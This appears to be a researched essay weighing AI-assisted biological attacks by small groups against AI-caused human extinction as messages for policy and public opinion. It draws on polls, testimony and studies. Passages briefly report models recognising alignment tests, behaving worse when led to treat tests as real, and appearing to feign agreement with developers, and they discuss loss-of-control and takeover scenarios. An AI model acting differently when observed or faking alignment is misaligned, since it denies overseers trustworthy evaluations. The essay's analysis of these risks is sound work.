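# AI-Assisted Biological Attacks by Small Groups and Human Extinction: Two Ways of Communicating AI Risk

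## What is being compared: small-scale biological attacks and human extinction

Two disasters recur in warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In one, a lone person or a small group uses an AI system to help make and release a dangerous pathogen. In the other, every human being dies, in most versions because AI systems have escaped human control. Scientists, company heads and campaigners who want governments to act on AI disagree about which of these to talk about. A biological attack is easy to picture and resembles threats that governments already handle. Extinction would be worse, and it is the real reason some of them are worried. The choice depends on facts about biology, AI and audiences, and the argument gets confused early because people use the same few words for different things.

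### The terms

*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with the help of an AI system. *Loss of control* is harm from AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that the developers cannot stop. It can cause deaths that nobody wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with nominees from over 30 countries among its advisers, makes nearly the same distinction. It puts biological weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions".

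*Extinction risk* is the probability that every human dies. *Catastrophe* is a looser word for an event that kills very many people but that humanity survives. The number of deaths required differs from study to study, and the glossary that Bengio and colleagues provide has no entry for "catastrophe". A forecast of catastrophe therefore means little unless it states how many deaths would count as one.

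A *small actor* is an individual, or a group of a few people, without a state's resources. The term covers both novices and trained virologists, who pose different problems. In the trials that measure what AI adds, a *novice* is a participant with little or no laboratory training. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. By contrast, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the more than 100 national security experts surveyed that September saw the chief threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and for states. The same month, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in support of biological weapons. It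 interpreted the cases as evidence about research efforts associated with "state actors of concern", so they are little evidence about lone attackers.

Pathogens, journals and search engines existed before chatbots, so the quantity that matters for AI is *marginal risk*, the risk a technology adds to what was already possible without it. Researchers approach it through *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. High uplift does not guarantee high marginal risk, because a model might greatly help people with laboratory work but barely raise the risk if nobody with that help wanted to attack, or if some other obstacle stopped them. One such obstacle may be *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing.

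"AI" here refers to two kinds of tool. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language and bring together existing written knowledge. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data that can predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. These design tools used to require expertise, but AI agents can now operate some of them on a user's behalf, so the distinction between the two kinds is becoming less clear.

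### Deaths, timing, assumptions and who can act

The difference in deaths between the two warnings depends on which biological attack the speaker has in mind. The anthrax letters of 2001, which Transformer describes as the deadliest bioweapon in modern US history, killed five people. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on what might follow if malicious people had "an easy way to kill millions of people". Both are biological attacks by small actors, but their death tolls differ by a factor of roughly a million. Extinction would kill far more people than either and leave nobody to recover. An attack that killed ten million people would rank among the worst events of any century, but more than 99 percent of humanity would survive and could rebuild and prepare for the next attack.

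Timing used to separate warnings about biological attacks from warnings about extinction more clearly than it does now. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI systems might be open to large-scale biological misuse in two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. He classed threats to humanity as a whole separately, as long-term risks. In the survey that Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70 percent of the experts thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Anthropic said its five cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude.

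Extinction warnings now include dates too. In September 2026, days after OpenAI's leaders had said that AI was speeding into a scary and uncontrollable phase, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported even starker statements from people at Anthropic. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) quoted a former employee who gave "the end of the decade" as a possible date, and current staff agreed. These people may be wrong about the date, but those who warn of extinction no longer accept the 2023 division of warnings into "near-term misuse" and "long-term extinction".

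Untested assumptions are harder to count. For a small actor to carry out an AI-assisted biological attack, someone must want to do it, the AI system must provide real uplift, the attacker must manage the physical work, and the result must harm people on the scale the attacker intended. Researchers can test parts of this, such as uplift, but they use harmless stand-in tasks because laws and treaties restrict more realistic tests. No trial can test motive, and there are few past attacks to study. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history.

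Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. Models have advanced since then. Even if all three conditions were met, extinction might not follow, because AI systems that nobody controls might marginalize humanity but leave it alive. Experts disagree sharply about these risks. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

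Human extinction requires more untested assumptions than a biological attack does, as long as the attack is small. Almost everything needed for an attack that kills a handful of people has happened before. A pandemic that kills millions requires a pathogen that spreads widely and a public health response that fails, and the idea that a small actor could cause one is much more speculative than the idea that a small actor could mail anthrax. A warning oversells the risk if it cites the death toll of a pandemic but treats it as being as plausible as a small attack.

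The two risks also differ in how many people can act to reduce them. Against biological attacks, AI developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and can filter what gets through. Companies that sell DNA can carry out *synthesis screening*, which means checking both orders and customers. Health agencies can improve detection and vaccines, and legislators can require any of these measures. Much remains to be done. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards, and Transformer noted in February 2026 that US law did not require anyone to screen DNA orders. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. That is encouraging for pandemic prevention, but it complicates the argument of anyone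 who cites pandemics as a reason to regulate AI.

Fewer groups can act to prevent loss of control. The companies that build the most capable systems could refrain from building or deploying them, and governments could compel them to, but each government can do so only within its jurisdiction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the US nonprofit, said that reducing the extinction risk would take "global action" and compared the task with preventing nuclear war. DNA sellers and city health departments have no comparable role, with one exception that comes from the overlap between the two warnings.

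### Where the categories overlap

"Misuse" names a cause and "extinction" names an outcome, so nothing stops an event from being both.

| | Humanity survives | Everyone dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People intend the harm (misuse) | A small group releases a pathogen; the deaths range from a few to many millions | An engineered pandemic leaves no survivors |
| AI systems pursue unintended aims (loss of control) | AI systems do great damage or marginalise people, who live on | AI systems kill everyone, perhaps with a pathogen |

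Public debate mostly compares the top left of this table with the bottom right. The other two corners get less attention, though researchers take an engineered pandemic seriously as a route to extinction. Bettelheim and Owens list AI-enabled bioweapons among the worst-case scenarios researchers have raised for human extinction.

Small-scale biological attacks and human extinction differ in likelihood and mechanism. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach people everywhere and kill all of them, which is much harder than killing millions. A small group, such as a cult, also has little control over what happens after it releases a pathogen, whereas an AI system that nobody could stop might release the same pathogen and then go on acting against the survivors. Some defences would work against both. If an AI system needed synthetic DNA to carry out its aims, screening by DNA sellers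 would hinder it much as it hinders a human attacker.

### How both warnings entered politics in 2023

In its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

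The sentence gives no mechanism for extinction and mentions pandemics as a comparison to AI, so a reader could easily conclude that the signatories were thinking only of machines out of control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* was broader, describing extinction as one of a variety of risks that included cyberattacks and weaponization. In the press release, Hendrycks distinguished "immediate AI risks like malicious use" from the threat that future AI might pose to human existence. Yet when he explained the statement to a broadcaster, he listed people using AI to create bioweapons among the pathways to "societal-scale risks", according to *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023).

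Amodei took the biological warning to a Senate hearing on 25 July, eight weeks after the extinction statement. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, had mentioned similar concerns in testimony that March. Over the following months, Anthropic briefed a number of US officials on its own study of AI and biology, and by Amodei's account all of them found the results disquieting. Amodei had signed the extinction statement, as had the two professors who testified beside him, Bengio and Stuart Russell, but he chose to direct the senators' attention to biology.

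Amodei's written testimony described "large-scale destruction" through biology and associated existential risk only with highly capable autonomous systems. Senators of both parties expressed alarm. Within a day, news coverage had merged the two risks. The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) included the claim that the bioweapons risk "could cause human extinction".

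### What a warning can do

A warning can work in at least three ways. People can believe it. It can raise the issue's *salience*, meaning how high the public ranks the issue among its concerns. Or it can lead someone with authority to adopt a specific measure, such as a law, a budget line or a company rule.

Belief is the easiest to poll, and on that count both warnings are doing well in the United States. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Belief can also move in one part of the public and stay put in another. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of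 liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. (Concern isn't quite belief, either. A person can worry about something they think improbable.)

These figures don't show how AI ranks against the cost of living or health care as a concern. Someone can tell a pollster that they are very concerned about human survival and still vote based on the cost of rent. Public support for a measure also doesn't mean it will be adopted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, but a legislature or regulator would have to impose that requirement. Officials may also act on a private briefing that the public never hears about, so a warning can lead to a measure without making the issue salient to the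 public.

The warnings of 2023 also had different purposes. According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety statement was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and it proposes no law. Amodei asked the Senate for specific measures, including mandatory safety tests for new models, with priority given to national security risks such as biology. Faulting the statement for not producing a law, or the testimony for not changing poll results, would mean judging each by the other's purpose.

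A warning can also do harm by drawing an attacker's interest to a method, a danger called *attention hazard*. This danger is greatest for the biological message, because it has to persuade the public that a certain kind of attack is feasible, and would-be attackers hear it too.

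## The case for leading with concrete misuse

People who would rather warn of misuse than of extinction usually rely on five premises. The first is that a misuse scenario doesn't require superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human. The second is that it has precedents, and the third is that researchers can test its main claim in trials. The fourth is that its remedies are specific, and each would be somebody's job to carry out. The fifth is that listeners can picture it. Only the fifth is purely about persuasion. The other four are claims about the world, though a speaker who can point to a precedent or a trial will also find it easier to convince people.

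### The five premises

Someone warning about misuse, unlike someone warning about loss of control, doesn't have to explain why an AI system would act against its developers, because the harmful intention belongs to a human. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei opens the discussion of misuse by supposing that developers have solved the control problem. He thinks great danger would remain, because until now few people have had both the ability and the wish to cause mass death, and AI could change that. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. A model would remove that obstacle if it could guide an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support guides someone through a computer fault. Amodei believed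 that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could do this for someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology.

That would be a very capable model, but nowhere near a superintelligence. The premise is weaker for the essay's worst case, "mirror life", which refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Such organisms might conceivably destroy all life on Earth. Amodei expected that only an AI system far beyond those of January 2026 could greatly speed up the discovery of mirror life. Misuse on the scale of extinction may therefore depend on very advanced AI.

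Amodei cites three precedents: Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded capture for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001; and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. These cases show that skilled people do occasionally want to kill strangers, but none involved a contagious agent. According to Amodei, even these attackers could not make or obtain one. There is also no precedent for a biological attack assisted by AI, though Amodei notes that attackers have used language models for other kinds of violence.

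The clearest advantage of the misuse warning is that it is easier to test. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes an ideal experiment in which researchers give capable people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that has everything except the model. Because that experiment is too dangerous to run, researchers can set harmless stand-in tasks instead. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise participants over chat, to find out where advice helps most. The cheapest tests, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, only ask the model biology questions. Answering questions is easier than coaching somebody through a real project, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous yet, but passing is much weaker evidence that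 a model is dangerous.

Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This is a company's estimate about its own product, and only controlled trials by outsiders can settle whether it holds up. Loss of control is harder to test, because the test has to establish how a model would behave when it was free to act, and a model may behave differently under test. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations as tests. When researchers altered another model internally so that it treated a test as real use, its behaviour got worse.

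To reduce the risk, DNA sellers can screen synthesis orders, and AI developers can run *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. Anthropic has run them since mid-2025. In 2023, Amodei proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, oversee safety testing of new models. In his 2026 essay, he favours starting with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and suggests that the time for a law aimed specifically at biological weapons "may be approaching soon".

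However, an owner can neglect the job. In January, Amodei pointed out that nothing required companies to keep their classifiers, and that each could save money by dropping them. Some copies of a model have no responsible owner. Karnofsky warns that a developer's restrictions offer little protection once somebody else has the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), either because they were stolen or because the developer published them.

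The remaining premise is about persuasion. Amodei conceded to the Senate in 2023 that long-term risks "might sound like science fiction". The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, took up the two-year biological timeline at the same hearing and said that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". That spring Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had shown White House officials how a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon. Riley Griffin reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that the demonstration made a strong impression. President Biden's executive order on AI that October included measures against biological misuse, but officials were hearing about AI from many sources by then, so it is hard to say how much of the order resulted from the briefing.

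### Three versions of the argument

Someone who accepts all five premises could conclude that people should talk about misuse instead of extinction, as a first step towards talking about extinction, or because misuse matters in itself. Speakers switch between these three conclusions, but each requires very different evidence.

Talking about misuse instead of extinction is the version of this case that needs the most support. Its defenders would have to show that the misuse message moves the public or officials more than the extinction message does. Unless they think the extinction risk is negligible, they would also have to show that the resulting measures reduce it. A speaker who is mainly afraid of extinction but talks only about pathogens is hiding the main reason for speaking, and audiences may resent that if they find out.

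Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, come close to this position. They argue that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They say campaigners should talk about nearer harms instead, and that the resulting public pressure would create "policy demand" for rules that also address the gravest risks. But the harms they recommend are lost jobs and damage to children, the two themes that did best in their message tests, rather than pathogens. A biological attack is closer to most people's experience than an AI takeover, and by their reasoning it helps that nearly everyone remembers a pandemic. But it is further from that experience than losing a job, and a warning about it is still a warning about mass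 death. Their general claim may therefore not support the biological message.

Their plan also depends on public pressure over one harm carrying over to another. A law that protects workers from automation may do nothing about loss of control. The same problem arises for biology, since most protective measures there have nothing to do with AI, as Manheim pointed out.

In 2023, Amodei argued for addressing misuse first as a step toward dealing with long-term risks. He told senators that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard to approach through policy, and that it might be best to work on more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes him as choosing to focus on the medium term because of its "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Large-scale misuse was less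 imminent than biased chatbots and less severe than extinction, but it was high in both imminence and severity.

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked out what such practice could look like. Under an *if-then commitment*, if an AI model has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. In his running example, the model could advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

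People who disagree about when or whether the capability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects it within a year expects strong protections by then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than some tests. When Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published similar frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would. He was explaining a policy tool rather than advising campaigners, but his example shows that misuse appeals to people who draft rules because they can define the threshold in advance.

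The step works only if what people learn from misuse carries over to loss of control in time. Some of it should. Against either danger, companies will need to test models before release, guard the weights and accept that a test result can delay a launch. Amodei told the Senate that the same testing regime could measure whether autonomous systems were able to escape control. Other parts won't carry over. For example, a filter that stops a user from getting dangerous advice does little about an AI system that pursues its own aims.

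The timing is more worrying. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks what if-then commitment people would have written about misaligned AI in 2020. The triggers it suggests are models that appear deceptive or that feign agreement with their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should behave as though they had made the commitment and pause development. No company had promised this, and a careful drafter in 2020 might have set a higher bar. The point is still awkward for anyone who wants to begin with misuse and move on later, because development has continued despite signs that might once have seemed a good reason to stop.

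By 2026, Amodei had begun to discuss loss of control directly. His essay lists five kinds of risk, with loss of control first and misuse by small actors second, and he discusses objections and defences separately for each. He now objects to the way some people talked about AI risk in 2023 and 2024. He blames sensational voices, with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", for a backlash that he thinks was inevitable and that polarised the issue. He offers this as an impression. It is consistent with the gap that YouGov found opening between liberals and conservatives, but alarming language may not have caused that gap. A speaker could also follow his advice to be precise and admit uncertainty while talking about extinction, as he does.

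The argument for leading with misuse requires the least proof when it rests on misuse mattering in itself. Defenders of this version need to show that AI adds enough marginal risk to justify a public warning, and that the warning does more good than harm once attention hazard is counted, but they don't need to show anything about extinction.

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a warning of this kind in his annual address on 13 October 2026. He said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he said this had not yet happened, and that he worried about "comparatively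 low sophistication actors" gaining capability if governments failed to set effective guardrails. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the government's AI Security Institute and other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

McCallum focused on terrorism because countering it is MI5's job, not to steer his audience away from loss of control. In the same speech he called AI a risk in itself, and a year earlier he had said that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential for harm even if it never "meant" any, as iNFOnews' *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025) reported. His speech is good evidence that a security service takes the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of how large it is. The AI-assisted plotting that he said MI5 had caught involved reconnaissance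 and methods of attack, and the press accounts mention no biological plot.

Amodei's essay makes the fullest case for this version, and it includes what he considers the best objection, one he says he has rarely heard. Even if models could help with a biological attack, the people who might want to commit one may not use them. Such an attack might well infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and would take months of patience. Amodei grants all this but calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown plenty of patience, and one person who wants to kill as many people as possible is enough. He thinks attacks probably won't begin as soon as they become widely possible. But over a few years and across millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major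 attack, potentially with millions of casualties.

This argument rests on a small probability of an enormous loss, as do many people's arguments for taking extinction seriously. Anyone who finds it convincing for pandemics can't reasonably dismiss extinction just for being improbable. They would need another reason to treat the two risks differently, such as better evidence about pathogens or better remedies, and those reasons depend on the earlier premises about testing and owners.

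### The commercial-interest objection

Several people who have made this case have ties to Anthropic. Amodei runs the company. Casagrande tested its chatbot for it before he went to the White House. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company after writing about if-then commitments.

A sceptic could suspect developers of several motives for emphasising misuse. A company that warns its product might help somebody kill millions is also saying that the product is very powerful. Rich companies can meet strict safety rules more easily than small rivals can, and developers who give their models away may be unable to meet them at all. Misuse is also a comfortable danger for a developer to discuss, because the bad intentions are the customer's and the danger implies that better filters are the answer, whereas a warning about extinction invites the reply that the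 company should stop building its models.

Amodei raised that reply himself at the start of his 2023 testimony, asking why anyone who believed the risks were so severe would develop the technology at all. He answered that the benefits would be profound, and that adversaries of the United States would keep developing AI even if it stopped. He also said that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to build them and to anticipate risks. A critic will notice that all three answers favour Anthropic continuing its business.

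His better evidence is about cost. In some of Anthropic's models, the classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running them, which cuts into the company's margins. The disclosure laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt smaller companies. In 2023, Amodei also told senators that rigorous testing standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome", which he would have had little reason to say if the aim was only to sell more AI. In its September 2026 disclosure about Claude, Anthropic did not claim that the users involved meant harm, as EconoTimes notes, so the disclosure was more restrained than advertisements usually are.

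None of this proves that Anthropic is acting without self-interest. The 5 percent is Amodei's own figure, and a law that made every company run classifiers would remove the disadvantage Anthropic now accepts. A company might support many of the same rules whether it was sincere or calculating. But a motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, and McCallum, who has no models to sell, named the same danger. The objection is a good reason to give less weight to what a developer reports about its own products and more to trials that somebody else designed and ran.

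## The case for speaking about extinction directly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that people who fear extinction should say so. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is superintelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares criticises people who fear extinction but talk to politicians about lost jobs or "ChatGPT-enabled bioterrorists" instead.

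Soares gives four reasons for speaking about extinction directly. Substituting one worry for another is dishonest, and listeners notice. Officials have responded well to frank talk. Remedies for misuse don't stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may be too little time to persuade people gradually. Soares accepts that bioterrorism is a real problem, so he doesn't object to someone like McCallum, who warns about pathogens because they are what worries him.

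### Whether listeners notice

Soares's point about honesty is partly practical. People tend to argue badly for a cause they consider secondary, because they already know why it is secondary. Their listeners decide that the speakers are confused or hiding something, and stop trusting them.

Soares's main example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for much stronger rules. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks asking for so little made the warning less believable, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask only for a yearly report. He also thinks politicians did not see the bill as being about extinction, and cites Ted Cruz and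 J.D. Vance, who complained that AI regulation would help China or protect established companies.

This is weak evidence. Cruz and Vance objected to the costs of regulation, not to a hidden motive, and they might have objected even more to a stricter bill. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concedes that both of them read the episode as support for what they already believed.

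A better example comes from the comments on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay arguing that fear of engineered plagues is no reason to hurry towards superintelligence. One commenter refused to "politely pretend" that the argument came from a principled concern about biology, and accused its author of using it as a weapon in a dispute about AI takeover. The accusation may be unfair, because the essay discusses AI takeover openly. Still, it suggests that people known to fear extinction will attract suspicion when they talk about pathogens, even if they are sincere. But the commenter knew the factions in this debate well. Most senators and newspaper readers don't, so they may be less suspicious.

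The best reply to Soares is that it isn't deceitful for someone with two sincere worries to begin with the one the audience can act on, provided they don't hide the other. Amodei now talks about both risks. In November 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) described him as warning of bioweapons and of superintelligent AI wiping out humanity. It also called him "Doomer Dario", so candour about both risks doesn't prevent mockery. Soares's argument works against people who conceal their main reason for speaking, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

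### How officials have responded

Soares says politicians receive direct talk about superintelligence far better than talk about lesser issues. He describes a dinner where the other guests, who were worried about AI, mentioned only modest dangers. In one telling, the danger was AI helping Iranians make nuclear material, and in another, possibly about a different dinner, it was AI-assisted terrorism. An elected official replied that his own fear was much bigger: self-improving AI might wipe out humanity, and this could begin within three years.

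That official already held the belief, so the story doesn't show that frank talk persuades anyone. Like all the evidence about private meetings, the story comes from Soares himself, and he says he isn't free to share every detail. Nobody has given comparable groups of officials the two messages and recorded what they did next.

The endorsements for the book are easier to check, and MIRI is open about how selective they are. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five gave strong praise and one said they had no time. The other, retired general Jack Shanahan, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Most of the celebrities emailed without an introduction never replied. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it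 in public.

Five out of seven is a good result for a book with that title, and it is evidence against the idea that security professionals dismiss anyone who mentions extinction. Soares's friend from SB 1047 was surprised by it too, but pointed out that success in 2025 doesn't show that frankness would have worked in 2023. The silence from Congress is a bigger problem for the argument, because legislation needs politicians who will support it openly, and they risk nothing by agreeing in private.

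### Remedies and time

Soares's third argument is that a government could solve the problem of AI-assisted bioterrorism and still let companies build superintelligence. For years he has watched acquaintances in policy raise bioterrorism with officials, and as far as he can tell, this has led to nothing that would prevent superintelligence. He grants that the remedies overlap a little and that pointing out the overlap could win support.

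The overlap may be larger than he suggests. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He worries that if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Better security would therefore make a slowdown less risky, as well as keeping models away from terrorists. Christiano thought fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view.

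*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* suggests that even if every model refused to help with weapons, AI would still speed up biology in general, so somebody would learn sooner how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. If that is right, concern about biology is itself a reason to slow AI down. Soares's claim holds for filters and checks on DNA orders, but not for every remedy that biological risk might justify.

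He also argues that nobody can count on having years to lead people from familiar dangers up to superintelligence. Later forecasts partly support him. For *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two researchers in November 2026 about the chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Ege Erdil put it at around 20 percent, which is still too high for anyone to plan on a decade of gentle persuasion. The gradual approach has also had three years already, since Amodei proposed to the Senate in 2023 that work on nearer risks could serve as practice.

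But a shortage of time can also favour the misuse message. Officials already have agencies and laws for dealing with biological weapons, whereas advocates would first have to convince them that the danger from superintelligence exists. The argument from time therefore depends on how much quick action on misuse would also reduce the risk from superintelligence, since otherwise it would be a distraction.

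### The argument from stakes

Another reason to name extinction is that it may be far worse than any catastrophe people survive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would consider each outcome worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

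With eight billion people alive, the 99 percent war would kill 7.92 billion, and the total war would kill 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war than between the 99 percent war and the total war. He thought the second difference was much greater, because survivors of the 99 percent war could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time, while the total war would leave no descendants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives, which is over a million for every person now alive. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, quotes a similar estimate, by which the total war would be "something like a million times worse".

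Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think that an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody, and that people who never exist can't be harmed. On their view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, and the lost future would add little or nothing to how bad it is.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public agrees with Parfit. They asked British adults to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between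 the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants, assigned at random, saw one of four changed versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third added a reminder to think about long-term consequences, and the fourth said that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The study had 1,251 British participants, and the researchers repeated it with 855 Americans. They also gave the original and the good-future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

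| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

All the changed versions raised the percentage, although among Americans the increase from the sterility version was small enough to be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. People do mind extinction, though. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent called it bad, and most felt strongly that it needs to be prevented.

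These results are a problem for a speaker who relies on Parfit's argument. Most listeners will think that killing everyone is only somewhat worse than killing nearly everyone, unless the speaker also talks about the distant future. The most persuasive version promised a utopia, which no honest speaker can do. The results also suggest that people who work on extinction risk are poor judges of how their message sounds, since 86 percent of them shared Parfit's judgment without prompting, compared with only about a fifth of the public.

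Stressing the stakes may not change people's priorities either. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, had 251 Americans rank eight issues by importance. Reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of a whole city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. This question lowered the median probability at which people said preventing extinction should come first from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when dividing limited resources between extinction and issues such as health care, the participants who had considered the city gave extinction no more weight than the others did. The researchers collected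 these answers between 2022 and 2024 and asked about extinction from any cause, so attitudes to AI in late 2026 may differ.

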